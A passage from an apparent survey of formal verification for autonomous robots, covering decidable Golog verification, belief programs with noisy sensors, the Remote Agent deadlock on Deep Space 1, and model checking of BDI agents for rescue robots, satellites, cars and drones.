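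By the fifth round, nothing changes at the other two points either, so the method stops. The queue is empty at the start, so the run exists, and in it nobody asks for coffee. The theory allows infinitely many people to make requests, but the method never has to list them because only the number of waiting requests matters.

### When no method can succeed

Claßen and Lakemeyer's method doesn't always stop. The conditions may keep changing from round to round, and no algorithm can always tell whether two formulas of ordinary first-order logic are equivalent. Claßen, Liebenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs*, found a combination of restrictions under which it must stop:

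- Formulas may use only two variables, although they may use each more than once.
- Each action may change only the things it names, or its effects may not depend on anything that can change. Locking a door qualifies. Setting off a bomb that kills everyone nearby does not.
- When the program leaves the robot to choose an object, it must choose from a finite list.

Claßen and colleagues also proved that all three restrictions are needed. Without the last one, for example, a robot could use an endless supply of objects as the cells of a computer's memory tape, and its program could imitate any computer program. A method that always determined whether the robot reaches a particular state would then also determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

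The method was applied to a robot that collects dirty dishes, with two dishes and two rooms, to check whether some dish could stay dirty forever. After one round, the result is that this can happen only if a dish is dirty at the start. That is correct for the formula used, which requires the dish to be dirty at every moment, including the first. But the program lets the robot choose either room on each trip, so it could keep going to room 1 while a dish reported in room 2 an hour after the start stays dirty. To find this fault, the analyst would have to ask whether the robot eventually collects every reported dish.

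A different restriction allows infinitely many objects but limits how many are present at once. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) describes a warehouse robot with k storage places and a shipping dock, each of which holds one item. An unlimited number of different items may pass through over the years, but never more than k + 1 at a time. The analyst can treat two situations as the same if they differ only in which particular items fill the places, which leaves finitely many cases. Verification is then decidable, meaning that an algorithm always gives an answer, though in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. As with the coffee queue, the bound depends on a claim about the environment, in this case that nothing arrives while the dock is occupied.

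More recent work also uses the outside analysis to make the robot's choices. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024) treats the program as a game between the robot and its environment. It looks for a way of resolving the program's open choices that meets the specification whatever the environment does, so the robot wouldn't have to work them out while running.

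### Acting on degrees of belief

The robots so far have either known something or not known it. With an unreliable sensor, a robot can only become more or less confident. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque added degrees of belief to the situation calculus in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*. Belle and Levesque later used them in belief programs, a version of Golog in which every test refers to the robot's degrees of belief. (BDI agents, the subject of a later section, also act on stored beliefs.)

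Suppose a robot has to decide whether a path is clear. It starts with a belief of 0.5 that it is, and it takes its sensor to be right 80 per cent of the time, whether the path is clear or blocked. Its program is:

while 0.1 ≤ belief(clear) ≤ 0.9: read the sensor

if belief(clear) > 0.9: enter; otherwise: turn back

By Bayes' rule, a "clear" reading multiplies the odds that the path is clear by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a "blocked" reading divides them by 4. The robot's belief therefore depends only on how many more "clear" than "blocked" readings it has had:

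| "Clear" minus "blocked" readings | Belief that the path is clear |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16/17 ≈ 0.94, so it enters |
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.2 |
| −2 | 1/17 ≈ 0.06, so it turns back |

How often does it enter a blocked path? Take the readings in pairs. If the path is blocked, both readings in a pair are wrong with probability 0.2² = 0.04, and the robot enters. Both are right with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and it turns back. Otherwise they cancel out and it starts again from 0.5. The probability that it ends up entering is

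0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64) = 1/17

or about 5.9 per cent. If half of all paths are clear, 1 in 17 of the paths it enters is blocked, so its belief of 16/17 is exactly as high as it should be.

Now suppose the sensor is really right only 70 per cent of the time. The robot still uses 80 per cent in its calculations, so it still enters with a belief of 94 per cent. But the probability of entering a blocked path is now

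0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.09/0.58 ≈ 15.5 per cent

The robot has reasoned correctly from a false premise. An analyst who checked only that it never enters when its belief is below 0.9 would find no fault with either sensor.

The robot's starting belief also matters. If the sensor really is 80 per cent accurate but nine paths in ten are blocked, the robot still enters only 1 in 17 of the blocked paths. But because clear paths are so rare, 36 per cent of the paths it enters are blocked, even though it is 94 per cent confident each time that the path is clear.

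A robot could detect some of these errors itself. With an 80 per cent sensor, the two readings in a pair should disagree 32 per cent of the time, and with a 70 per cent sensor, 42 per cent. A robot that counted the disagreements would eventually detect the difference, if its designer had included the check. Counting wouldn't help with a sensor that makes the same mistake each time, like the laser scanner pointed at a glass door.

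*On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) provides a logic in which a robot's beliefs about its sensors and actions can differ from the truth. In the paper's example, a robot on a line is looking for coffee at position 2. It is at position 0 but thinks it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. It knows that when it tries to move one unit, it moves only half the time. It believes its coffee sensor is perfect, but the sensor gives a false positive 10 per cent of the time when the robot is one unit away from the coffee.

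The robot tries to move and then reads the sensor. It gets to position 1 with probability 0.5, and the sensor then wrongly detects coffee with probability 0.1. So there is a 0.05 probability that the robot becomes certain it has reached the coffee while still one unit short. This is the only way it can become certain within two steps.

Liu and Lakemeyer proved that no algorithm can verify all belief programs, even if the effects of each action never depend on the state of the world. If effects may depend on the state in a limited way, no algorithm can verify even all the programs that use no sensors. They proved this by showing that belief programs can imitate a kind of randomised machine for which no algorithm can determine whether some input makes it succeed with at least a given probability. It is still unknown whether an algorithm exists for one very restricted case.

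The problem becomes decidable if the property limits the number of steps. The coffee robot might start at any of infinitely many positions from 0 downwards, but for a two-step property these fall into three groups: 0, −1 and everything below −1. From −1 or lower, the robot can't become certain within two steps, so an analyst can't guarantee even the 5 per cent chance for every possible start.

For the robot at the path, "it eventually decides" has no step limit, but "it decides within six readings" does. The probability that it decides within six readings is 1 − 0.32³, or about 97 per cent, if the sensor is as good as the robot believes, and about 93 per cent if the sensor is right only 70 per cent of the time. The properties in Liu and Lakemeyer's logic describe only the robot's beliefs and the probability that it will come to hold them. To verify how often the robot enters a blocked path,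 an analyst would also need a formula about the path itself.

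## Does a robot that plans for itself still need outside verification?

The theory assumes that when the coffee robot concludes it should pick up a cup, it does so. A real robot needs more software to turn each conclusion into commands, and that software can fail even when the reasoning is right. This happened in May 1999 to Remote Agent, a NASA program that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for parts of one week.

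Spacecraft operators usually send up detailed lists of timed commands. They gave Remote Agent goals instead, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and it worked out the commands itself. This is attractive when the spacecraft is far away. The best figure for Remote Agent's distance is nearly 120 million km, which a radio signal takes more than six minutes to travel. It comes from *computer program assumes spacecraft command*, a press release that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory issued on the day Remote Agent took over, and it agrees with the mission's public log. *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* put the spacecraft 307 times as far away as the Moon shortly before the experiment. *Model Checking Programs*, by Visser, Havelund and colleagues, gives 60,000 miles, only a quarter of the way to the Moon. That figure has probably lost three zeros, because a NASA award page gives more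 than 60,000,000 miles (96.5 million km).

### What Remote Agent reasoned about

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes Remote Agent's three main parts in detail. Each part combined general-purpose software with a stored model of the spacecraft.

The planner reasoned about activities and time. If the goal was to help determine the spacecraft's position, the planner could derive from its model that the spacecraft had to take pictures of asteroids, keep the camera pointed at each asteroid while photographing it, and might need to turn first. The planner also had to obey rules such as taking no pictures while the engine was thrusting. A plan contained 15 to 25 activities that the spacecraft could carry out and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

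The executive broke each activity down into commands and kept track of what had to stay true while the activity ran. For example, the camera had to stay on while it took pictures, so the task in charge would lock the property "camera on" to prevent other tasks from switching it off. If the camera went off anyway, the executive would try to restore it. If nothing worked, it would put the spacecraft on standby and request a new plan.

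Livingstone, the diagnosis program, inferred which parts were working. It tracked the executive's commands and predicted what the sensors should read. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of working and broken parts that would explain them. For example, if current still flows after a command to switch a device off, the switch may be stuck. Livingstone then used the same model to find the least demanding repair. According to JPL's *remote agent experiment meets all objectives*, when engineers simulated a broken sensor in a test, Livingstone correctly identified the sensor as faulty rather than the device it was measuring.

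### Six weeks of modelling, one week of checking

In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center analysed part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes this work and a later analysis. The executive was written in Lisp, which SPIN can't analyse directly, so the researchers wrote a model by hand in SPIN's own language. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 by leaving out nearly everything that didn't affect the table of locks, and they limited the model to a few tasks and properties.

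The modelling took 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks. The checking took about a week, or less than a week according to Pecheur's *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*. Very little of that time was computer time, since each search covered at most about 200,000 states and typically took 20 seconds or less. Nobody proved that the simplified model kept all the program's errors, so the analysis could have missed some. But every error it found in the model was also in the Lisp code.

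The researchers checked two properties:

- **Release:** a task releases all its locks before it ends.
- **Abort:** if a locked property stops being true, every task that relies on it eventually ends, either by itself or because the executive stops it.

The first is a safety property. The second is a liveness property, with the form □(property broken → ◇ tasks informed).

Havelund and colleagues report five concurrency errors, which are errors in how processes running at the same time affect each other. One violated the release property and three violated the abort property. The fifth was harmless because it only made the program run some code twice.

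The release error could occur when a locked property broke just as a task was releasing its lock. The executive would interrupt the task, which then ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had anticipated such interruptions and made sure that a task interrupted at any other point would still release its locks, but they had not protected the releasing step itself.

### How a process can miss its wake-up call

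The abort error that matters most for what happened later involved the daemon, one of many processes that the executive ran. These processes took turns on one processor, and the programmers didn't control when it switched between them. The daemon compared the table of locks with a database of what was currently true on board, then slept until either changed. Each change woke any process waiting for it and added one to a counter.

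Something might also change while the daemon was awake and busy checking. Before going back to sleep, it therefore compared the counter with the value it remembered, and if the two differed, it checked again. Suppose both are at 7, and a task has locked "camera on":

| Step | Daemon | Other processes | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks the table and finds nothing wrong | – | 7 |
| 2 | sees that the counter is still 7 and decides to sleep | – | 7 |
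| 3 | – | record that the camera has gone off and send a wake-up signal, but the daemon isn't asleep yet | 8 |
| 4 | goes to sleep | – | 8 |

The daemon is now asleep while the camera is off, and the task that needs the camera has not been notified. If nothing else changes, the task never will be, which violates the abort property.

If the camera fails before step 1, the daemon's check detects the problem. If it fails between steps 1 and 2, the counter reveals it, and if it fails after step 4, the signal wakes the daemon. Only a failure between steps 2 and 4 goes unnoticed. That gap is so short that a test is unlikely to hit it, but SPIN tries every order of events. The researchers suggested putting steps 2 and 4 in a critical section, a stretch of code during which the processor cannot switch to another process.

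### What the tests covered

The SPIN analysis was a trial of the method, and NASA relied on testing to qualify Remote Agent for flight. Bernard and colleagues write that they designed their formal tests mainly to check the models of the spacecraft. As a side effect, the tests also checked the software that used those models.

The tests revealed that in some situations the planner reasoned correctly but couldn't find a plan in the time available. This was partly because the testers had assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, when real turns could take over an hour. The team then identified 25 times in the two-day schedule when the plan's structure would change, and ran 88 tests at or around them. They estimated that the planner would still fail for about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times, and prepared a procedure in case it did.

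### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday 17 May 1999. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues recall an anxious moment at the start, when the planner searched for its first plan differently than it had in rehearsals. The list of asteroids on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, which it solved correctly. Remote Agent then dealt with a simulated fault in the camera switch, made a new plan, took its pictures and started the engine.

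At around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent hadn't turned the engine off when it should have. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although it still responded to simple commands from the ground. The team used those commands to collect information and then ended the experiment. By late afternoon they had found the cause, a missing critical section.

Two processes were supposed to take turns. The first waited for a signal from the second, did its work and sent a signal back. It used the same kind of counter as the daemon, with the same gap. It checked the counter, found no new signal and began going to sleep. The second process sent its signal before the first was asleep, so the signal didn't wake it. The first process then went to sleep, and the second waited for a reply that the first would send only after waking up.

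This is a deadlock, in which each process waits for something that only the other can provide. The daemon would have woken at the next change on board, but neither of these two processes could ever wake. (Visser and colleagues call them the planner and the executive, whereas Nayak and colleagues place both inside the executive.)

Livingstone was still running, but it probably had nothing to diagnose, because it compared the spacecraft's behaviour with the commands it had received, and the engine was thrusting as last commanded.

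The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the designers had made sure that one command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could switch Remote Agent off. The team quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers chose not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur. Instead, the team spent about ten hours overnight designing and testing a six-hour experiment to cover the remaining 30 per cent of the objectives.

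This ran on Friday 21 May with the faulty code still on board, and the deadlock didn't recur. But a message about the engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's estimate of that state was wrong. The error was harmless, and Remote Agent met the rest of its objectives.

### Would verification have found the fault?

That Friday, the group at Ames decided to find out whether their methods could have caught the error. They had the executive's source code and knew that the failure involved messages between the planner and executive processes. They had no contact with the people who found the fault, and gave themselves until Monday.

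Some of the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday afternoon they gave these to the others without saying which part they suspected. The others wrote a small model in Java, and a program called Java PathFinder translated it for SPIN. By Sunday morning SPIN had found a deadlock, which proved to be the one that had occurred in flight.

This "clean room" exercise was a less independent test than it sounds. Members of both teams had recognised the pattern from 1997, and Havelund and colleagues say that this helped greatly to narrow the search. The exercise is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion. It is weaker evidence that the group would have found the fault by analysing the whole executive without a hint, especially since modelling a part of it had taken 12 person-weeks. (Later tools can check a program directly, without a hand-made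 model, as the next section describes.)

Verification had found the same mistake in different code, although Pecheur's slides claim that it had found this bug two years earlier. The programmers didn't write the code that deadlocked until after the first analysis had ended, so even a complete proof about the table of locks would not have covered it. The researchers could still have carried over the knowledge that this pattern is dangerous. According to Visser and colleagues, the programmers had put a critical section everywhere else the pattern occurred and forgot it once. In their Java version, an automatic search for unprotected shared variables found the omission immediately.

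### Why good planning didn't help

The planner had correctly included the end of thrusting in its plan, but it relied on the executive to keep carrying out that plan, an assumption that wasn't in its model of the spacecraft. Even with a better planner, the same executive would have stopped carrying out the plan, and the engine would still have been running on Tuesday morning.

Bernard and colleagues concluded that engineers should use formal methods on the underlying software as well as checking the models. They expect this to be expensive, but several missions can reuse the software and share the cost. Pecheur adds that a correct reasoning program with a correct model can still make a bad system, for example one that fails to recognise a fault.

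One deadlock isn't enough to estimate how often such faults occur in robots that plan, or even in Remote Agent. The two processes had gone through this exchange thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. If they did so 3,000 times, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 exchanges deadlock, but only under the conditions of those tests. The timing of the processes depends on what else the computer is doing, and Havelund and colleagues say that the testers hadn't anticipated the conditions in flight. In space, one run deadlocked within a day and a shorter one didn't, and two runs are too few to estimate a rate.

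The 1997 analysis provides slightly more evidence. It found four serious errors in about 3,000 lines of code, but this was early code from a single team, and the researchers had chosen a part with many interacting processes, where such errors are most likely.

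## Can the reasoning itself be verified?

Remote Agent failed in the software underneath its planner, but a robot can also fail by choosing the wrong action and carrying it out perfectly. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) propose a method for checking these decisions. The designer puts all the robot's high-level choices into one program, the agent, which explicitly stores its reasons for acting. Ordinary control software handles steering and braking. An analyst then verifies what the agent chooses, given its beliefs.

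### From events to beliefs

A safety property normally has the form □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes that". Liveness properties change in the same way, from ◇good to ◇B good.

They explain □B¬bad as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but the formula literally means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening, which is a stronger condition. The two differ when a robot has no belief either way. A robot with its camera unplugged never believes that there is a person in front of it, but it doesn't believe that the way is clear either. Several of the properties in their case studies avoid this problem by requiring a positive belief before an action. For example, a car may accelerate only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car ahead.

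Dennis and colleagues verify an agent's choices instead of their outcomes because, they argue, nobody can be certain what a robot's actions will do in the real world. A model of the robot and its surroundings has to simplify, and even the modeller may lose track of the simplifications. An analyst can check the agent's choices without such a model. Dennis and colleagues also compare the agent to the pilot or operator it replaces, and ask whether it would make the same decision as a person with the same information. For example, a pilot who trusts a faulty altimeter may crash without having made a bad decision.

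The collision proofs for ground robots, by contrast, left the choice of route open and proved that, given the physics, every permitted choice was safe.

### How a BDI agent chooses

A BDI agent chooses its actions from stored beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. Dennis and colleagues write their agents in Gwendolen, a language in which a programmer supplies plans of the form

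trigger : guard ← body

A plan's trigger is an event, such as a new goal or belief. Its guard lists what the agent must believe for the plan to apply. Its body is a list of steps, which can add or remove beliefs and goals or send commands to the motors.

While it runs, the agent repeatedly takes in perceptions and messages, updates its beliefs, selects an intention, finds a plan whose trigger and guard fit, and carries out the next step. It can also use rules to derive new beliefs from old ones. Unlike the robots that used projection, it doesn't predict the results of its actions. It picks from plans that a programmer wrote, so any foresight has to be in those plans already.

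Sensors return numbers, but the agent's guards refer to statements, so the group's satellites use a component called the abstraction engine to turn the numbers into statements. For instance, it receives fuel pressures and passes on the belief that a thruster is broken.

### Checking the program itself

To check Remote Agent with SPIN, researchers had to write a model of it by hand. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) doesn't need a handwritten model, because it runs the agent's actual code. It extends a later version of Java PathFinder, which executes Java programs on a special virtual machine. Wherever the program could continue in more than one way, the machine saves the program's state, follows one continuation, and later returns to try the others. The Gwendolen interpreter is a Java program, so AJPF can run an agent this way and inspect its beliefs, goals and intentions as it runs.

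The analyst still has to supply perceptions. Dennis and colleagues read through the code to find every perception that could reach the agent. Each time the agent acts, a small test environment picks a random selection from that list. AJPF explores every possible selection, so the agent receives every combination of the listed perceptions, in every order. Some combinations make little sense, such as a driver braking and accelerating at the same time. Dennis and colleagues are unsure whether to call that unrealistic, since a broken sensor might report it.

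The satellite study simplifies its search by letting perceptions change only when the agent acts, as if its reasoning took no time. The check therefore misses any change that arrives between two steps of reasoning, and Remote Agent stopped because a signal arrived in such a gap.

### A robot that looks for survivors

The simplest of the case studies is a robot searching for a person in the rubble of a collapsed building. The area is a grid of squares, and the robot can detect the person only from the same square. Its goal is to reach a point where it believes that it can leave. A square counts as unchecked if the robot isn't in it, hasn't marked it empty and hasn't seen a person there. The area counts as empty once the robot has marked every square empty. In plain words, the plans are:

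1. If you have no location yet, go to an unchecked square.
2. If there is nobody here and other squares are unchecked, mark this one empty and go to one of those.
3. If there is nobody here and no square is unchecked, mark this one empty.
4. If there is a person here, record that you have found someone.
5. If the area is empty, conclude that you can leave.

When the robot records a find, another plan sends the location to a second robot, which lifts the rubble. AJPF verified automatically that

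□(B can leave → (B found ∨ B area empty))

The robot never believes it can leave unless it also believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty.

To see what a violation looks like, suppose that a programmer rewrites plan 5 as "if no square is unchecked, conclude that you can leave" and moves it to the top of the list, and that the robot always uses the first plan that applies. The new condition sounds like the old one. But the square where the robot is standing never counts as unchecked, even if the robot has only just arrived. With two squares, AJPF could find this run:

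| What the robot perceives | Unchecked squares | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | left, right | goes to the left square |
| nobody | right | marks the left square empty, goes to the right square |
| a person | none | concludes that it can leave |

At the end, the robot believes it can leave, and it abandons a person it can see. It hasn't recorded a find or marked the right square empty, so the property is false.

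Ordinary tests could easily miss this fault. On a grid of nine squares, the faulty robot correctly reports a person in any of the first eight squares it visits, and correctly leaves if nobody is there. A test that puts one person in a random square has a one-in-nine chance of exposing the fault. AJPF checks what the robot does in every square both when it perceives a person and when it doesn't, so it always covers the case that exposes the fault.

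### From belief to fact

A result about beliefs can become a result about the world if someone adds assumptions. AJPF also verified that if the robot never believes it sees a person, then for every square it eventually believes that it is there:

□¬B human → ◇B at(s), for every square s

Dennis and colleagues combine this with three assumptions. The sensors are correct, so the robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square. The motors are correct, so the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there. And the person stays in one square throughout.

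It follows that the robot finds the person. Suppose it never believes it sees anyone. Then at some point it believes it is in the person's square. Because the motors are correct, it is there, and so is the person, who hasn't moved. Because the sensors are correct, the robot believes it sees the person, which contradicts the supposition. So at some point it believes it sees someone, and because the sensors are correct, that belief is true. A theorem prover found a proof automatically for the grid of nine squares.

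The argument depends on each of its assumptions. If the person can crawl, they may move from an unvisited square to one the robot has already marked empty. If concrete blocks the sensor, the robot can stand in the person's square and fail to detect them.

The motor assumption also isn't quite true of the program. When the robot moves on, its plan adds the belief that it is in the new square before sending the command to the motors, so even with perfect motors the robot is briefly wrong about where it is. If its wheels are stuck, it still comes to believe that it has visited all nine squares, sees nobody, marks them all empty and concludes that it can leave. Both properties that AJPF verified are true of that run. The group acknowledges that handling location this way would be dangerous on a real robot.

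The same method can combine results about several robots. AJPF can check the searching robot alone, to show that if it believes it has found someone, it eventually sends a message. It can then check the lifting robot alone, to show that if it receives such a message, it eventually believes that the person is free. If we assume that every message arrives, these two results imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free. This avoids checking every combination of the two robots' states, the problem that made swarms so hard to check.

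Sometimes AJPF cannot even verify that a robot will come to hold a belief. If the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear, that report may never come. AJPF can then verify only that the lifter eventually intends to free the person or already believes the person is free. To prove a stronger result, Dennis and colleagues assume that whenever the lifter has this intention, it eventually believes the rubble is gone.

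### Satellites in formation

The rescue robot was a demonstration, but the group had written its satellite agents before it thought of verifying them. A satellite in low Earth orbit is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes at each pass, which is a good reason to let it make its own decisions. Each of the group's satellites has thrusters along three axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch to the other line if one bursts. A separate leader agent assigns each of four satellites its position in a line or a square.

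Most of the properties depend on stated assumptions. "Planning succeeds" means that whenever the agent asks for a plan to reach a position, it eventually believes that it has one. "Flying succeeds" means that whenever it carries out such a plan, it eventually believes that it has arrived. These are some of the results, on a laptop:

| What AJPF verified | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If planning and flying succeed and no thruster can break, the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
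| The same if only thruster x can break, and switching fuel lines always cures it | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If planning succeeds and any thruster can break, the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A satellite reports that it is in position only if it believes that it is | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| If all four satellites respond, the leader eventually believes that they are in line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
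| If all four respond, then whenever the leader believes that they form a square, it eventually believes that they form a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The first row has two possible perceptions, each present or absent, which gives 4 combinations every time the agent acts. The third row has eight, which gives 256. The extra conditions needed for all three thrusters made the second property too large to check in a reasonable time, so Dennis and colleagues allowed only thruster x to fail.

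AJPF is also slow to produce each state, because it has to run an interpreter on top of a special virtual machine. In the third row it processed about 3.5 states a second, far fewer than SPIN did on Remote Agent, but it checks the program itself.

The checks found that the agent lacked plans for some rapid sequences of events, such as a thruster breaking after the satellite has aborted its manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster reporting a fault again. Testing had missed these errors, both in simulation, where a "gremlin" program broke parts, and on physical satellite models, which the group pushed off course by hand. In related work on the satellites, the group found that a message arriving at the wrong moment could make a satellite try to move to two places at once.

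The formulas need checking as well as the agents. Dennis and colleagues report that the leader never believes one satellite is in two positions at the same time. As printed, their formula rules out only the belief that a satellite is on the left, in the middle and on the right all at once. A leader that believed one satellite was both on the left and in the middle would satisfy it. The neighbouring formula has "or" where this one has "and", so the "and" may be a misprint, but AJPF would accept either version as a property to check.

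### Cars, aircraft and a rover

For cars, the group started from a cruise controller that other researchers had already proved safe in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. That proof allows a car to accelerate only if it is a safe distance from the car in front. It doesn't cover goals or the rules of the road. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that tries to drive at the speed limit, and a second version that follows the British Highway Code by keeping left except to overtake. They verified that

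□(A accelerate → B safe)

where A means that the agent has just taken the action. They also verified that the car changes lane only if it believes that the lane change is safe. So the extra goals never lead the agent to break the rules on which the KeYmaera proof depends, as long as its belief about the safe distance is right.

The group also wrote an agent for a pilotless aircraft and checked it against three of the Rules of the Air, which human pilots have to follow. Two aircraft meeting head-on must both turn right. Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. No aircraft may taxi without permission. Taken literally, the first two rules conflict when aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome. The group's formula for left turns avoids this by covering only turns that are part of normal navigation. Writing the rules as formulas makes such conflicts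 easier to notice, which someone has to do before an agent can follow the rules.

AJPF can check only the agent, and the Remote Agent deadlock shows why the rest of the system needs checking too. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, used a different tool to verify each part of a simulated Mars rover. The ground team makes most decisions for the real Curiosity, and a message takes 4 to 24 minutes each way. In the simulation, a Gwendolen agent patrols three places, skips any with too much radiation, and has to keep the rover's arm and mast closed in high wind.

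With AJPF, Cardoso and colleagues verified that whenever the agent sets off for A, B or C, it eventually believes that it is there. This property needs the assumption that the rover eventually arrives, which they do not list next to it. A rover stuck in sand never arrives, so it should never believe that it has. The satellite study did state the matching assumption.

They modelled the link between the agent and its surroundings in Dafny, a program verifier, and proved that the rover selects no action until its wheels, arm and mast are all ready, and that it is never at B while the radiation there is high. They used another model checker to show that a software component that sends a task to the arm eventually receives a result. They also added runtime monitors to test the Dafny model's assumptions while the rover drives, such as that wind speed and radiation are never negative, and that conditions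 count as fine when both are below 5. These monitors can catch impossible sensor readings, but not wrong readings that are plausible.

### What if the beliefs are false?

One objection to this approach is that an agent can satisfy all these properties and still hurt someone, because it may believe something false.

Suppose a car run by the cruise controller is one metre behind another car. Both are driving at 30 m/s and can accelerate and brake at 5 m/s². The rear car makes a decision every tenth of a second. To be sure of stopping behind the front car, it needs a gap of 6.05 m before it accelerates. Its present speed accounts for 6 m of that, because it covers 3 m before it can react and the speed it gains in that time adds another 3 m to its braking distance. If the routine that computes "safe" leaves out these 6 m, as the formula printed in Dennis and colleagues' preprint does, probably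 through a copying error, it requires a gap of only 5 cm. The agent then believes that it is safe and accelerates, the front car brakes hard, and they collide about a second later. Despite the collision, the property that the agent accelerates only when it believes that it is safe still holds.

A programmer could make the property true by having the agent add the belief "safe" just before it accelerates. The rescue robot did something similar with its location.

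Dennis and colleagues accept that their guarantees cover the robot's decisions and not the effects of those decisions. They respond by dividing the work into two parts. AJPF shows that the agent chooses correctly, given its beliefs. An engineer can show separately that the beliefs are accurate, using sensor tests, statistics, or a proof about braking distances. The assumptions that connect the two parts appear in the theorem, where a user can read them, instead of in a model's code. If the agent then causes an accident, its stored beliefs show whether it accelerated without believing that this was safe, which is a failure in the first part, or wrongly believed that it was safe, which is a failure in the second.

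This is a good reply to the objection that the method proves too little to be useful. It helps an engineer find a fault and distinguish a robot that knowingly takes a dangerous action from one that was misinformed. But the distinction doesn't help the people in the front car unless somebody also does the second part of the work, which is often harder. The survey by Li and colleagues found that researchers seldom state assumptions about sensing.

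The division isn't perfectly clean either. A robot that can choose when to look may be responsible for its own ignorance, like a driver who never checks the mirror. A property such as "it changes lane only if it believes that it is safe" doesn't require the belief to be recent. Beliefs also come in degrees, which can be miscalibrated, as with the robot that trusted its sensor too much. Dennis and colleagues hope to extend their method to probabilities, but their example is still a theorem about what the agent believes: if sensor data and actions are each right 98 per cent of the time, then 97 per cent of the time the agent never believes that it has reached a bad state.

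### Including the step from numbers to beliefs

In *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet agree with Dennis and colleagues that a faithful model of the world is out of reach and that explicit assumptions are better. But they also verify the components that Dennis and colleagues left out, which turn numbers into statements. Dinh and Holvoet call these monitors, although the components only translate readings. One of them, for example, reads the battery level and reports "ok", "low" or "critical", depending on two thresholds. The assumptions then refer to numbers, such as altitude and distance, rather than to the agent's beliefs about them.

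Their example is a drone that inspects electricity pylons, based on software that has flown on a real aircraft. Its decisions depend on 16 variables such as the battery state. Three of the properties they checked are:

- Whenever the drone's altitude is zero, it is at its landing place.
- The drone flies only if it has received the command to start.
- The drone eventually visits all three inspection points.

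The model checker nuXmv verified all three within a few seconds. When properties failed during development, nuXmv returned counterexamples, some of which revealed situations that Dinh and Holvoet hadn't thought of. They used the counterexamples to work out which assumptions each property needed.

Because the assumptions are explicit, a reader can question them. One is that the drone's altitude falls to zero only when it carries out its "land" action, which excludes crashes. If a motor fails over a field and the drone comes down there, the proof that it always lands in the right place doesn't apply.

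Another assumption is meant to exclude runs in which something blocks the drone forever. As printed, it requires that from some moment on, the drone is always flying towards a point it hasn't visited and always getting closer. In the version of the model where distances are whole numbers, no run can satisfy this, because a whole-number distance can't keep falling without reaching zero. Any property follows from an impossible assumption, even that the drone never visits anything. Dinh and Holvoet presumably meant that whenever the drone is flying towards such a point, it gets closer. An analyst can catch this kind of mistake by using the model checker to look for at least one run that satisfies all the assumptions.

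Even the corrected assumption isn't enough by itself in the other version of their model, which uses real numbers. The drone could halve its distance to a pylon at every step and never arrive, like the axe whose chops got smaller and smaller. Dinh and Holvoet don't print all their assumptions, so another one may exclude this. For models with infinitely many states, nuXmv searches for counterexamples up to a certain length, so it can miss a longer one. The search is complete when the model uses whole numbers within fixed limits, but that model is cruder.

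In principle, this approach could catch the faulty cruise controller. The analyst would check how the controller calculates "safe", and given assumptions about how the two cars move, the model checker could find the collision. It would still miss errors further upstream, because Dinh and Holvoet treat the software that recognises obstacles or estimates position as part of the environment. If that software reports a clear path through a glass door, the proof doesn't cover what happens next.

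### Rules that contradict each other

A robot can sometimes discover a false belief because it conflicts with another belief. Qu and Veres (2018), in *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning*, give the example of a robot that sees a book on a table and decides that it can't be Tom's, because Tom's copy is at his home. They use model checking to test whether a robot's rules, beliefs and planned actions are consistent. A programmer can run the check during design, or the robot can run it while it works.

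In their method, every statement is true, false or unknown, and every rule has a condition and a result. At each step, all the rules whose conditions are true take effect together. Suppose the delivery robot has these two rules:

person ahead → stop

in doorway ∧ door closing → ¬stop

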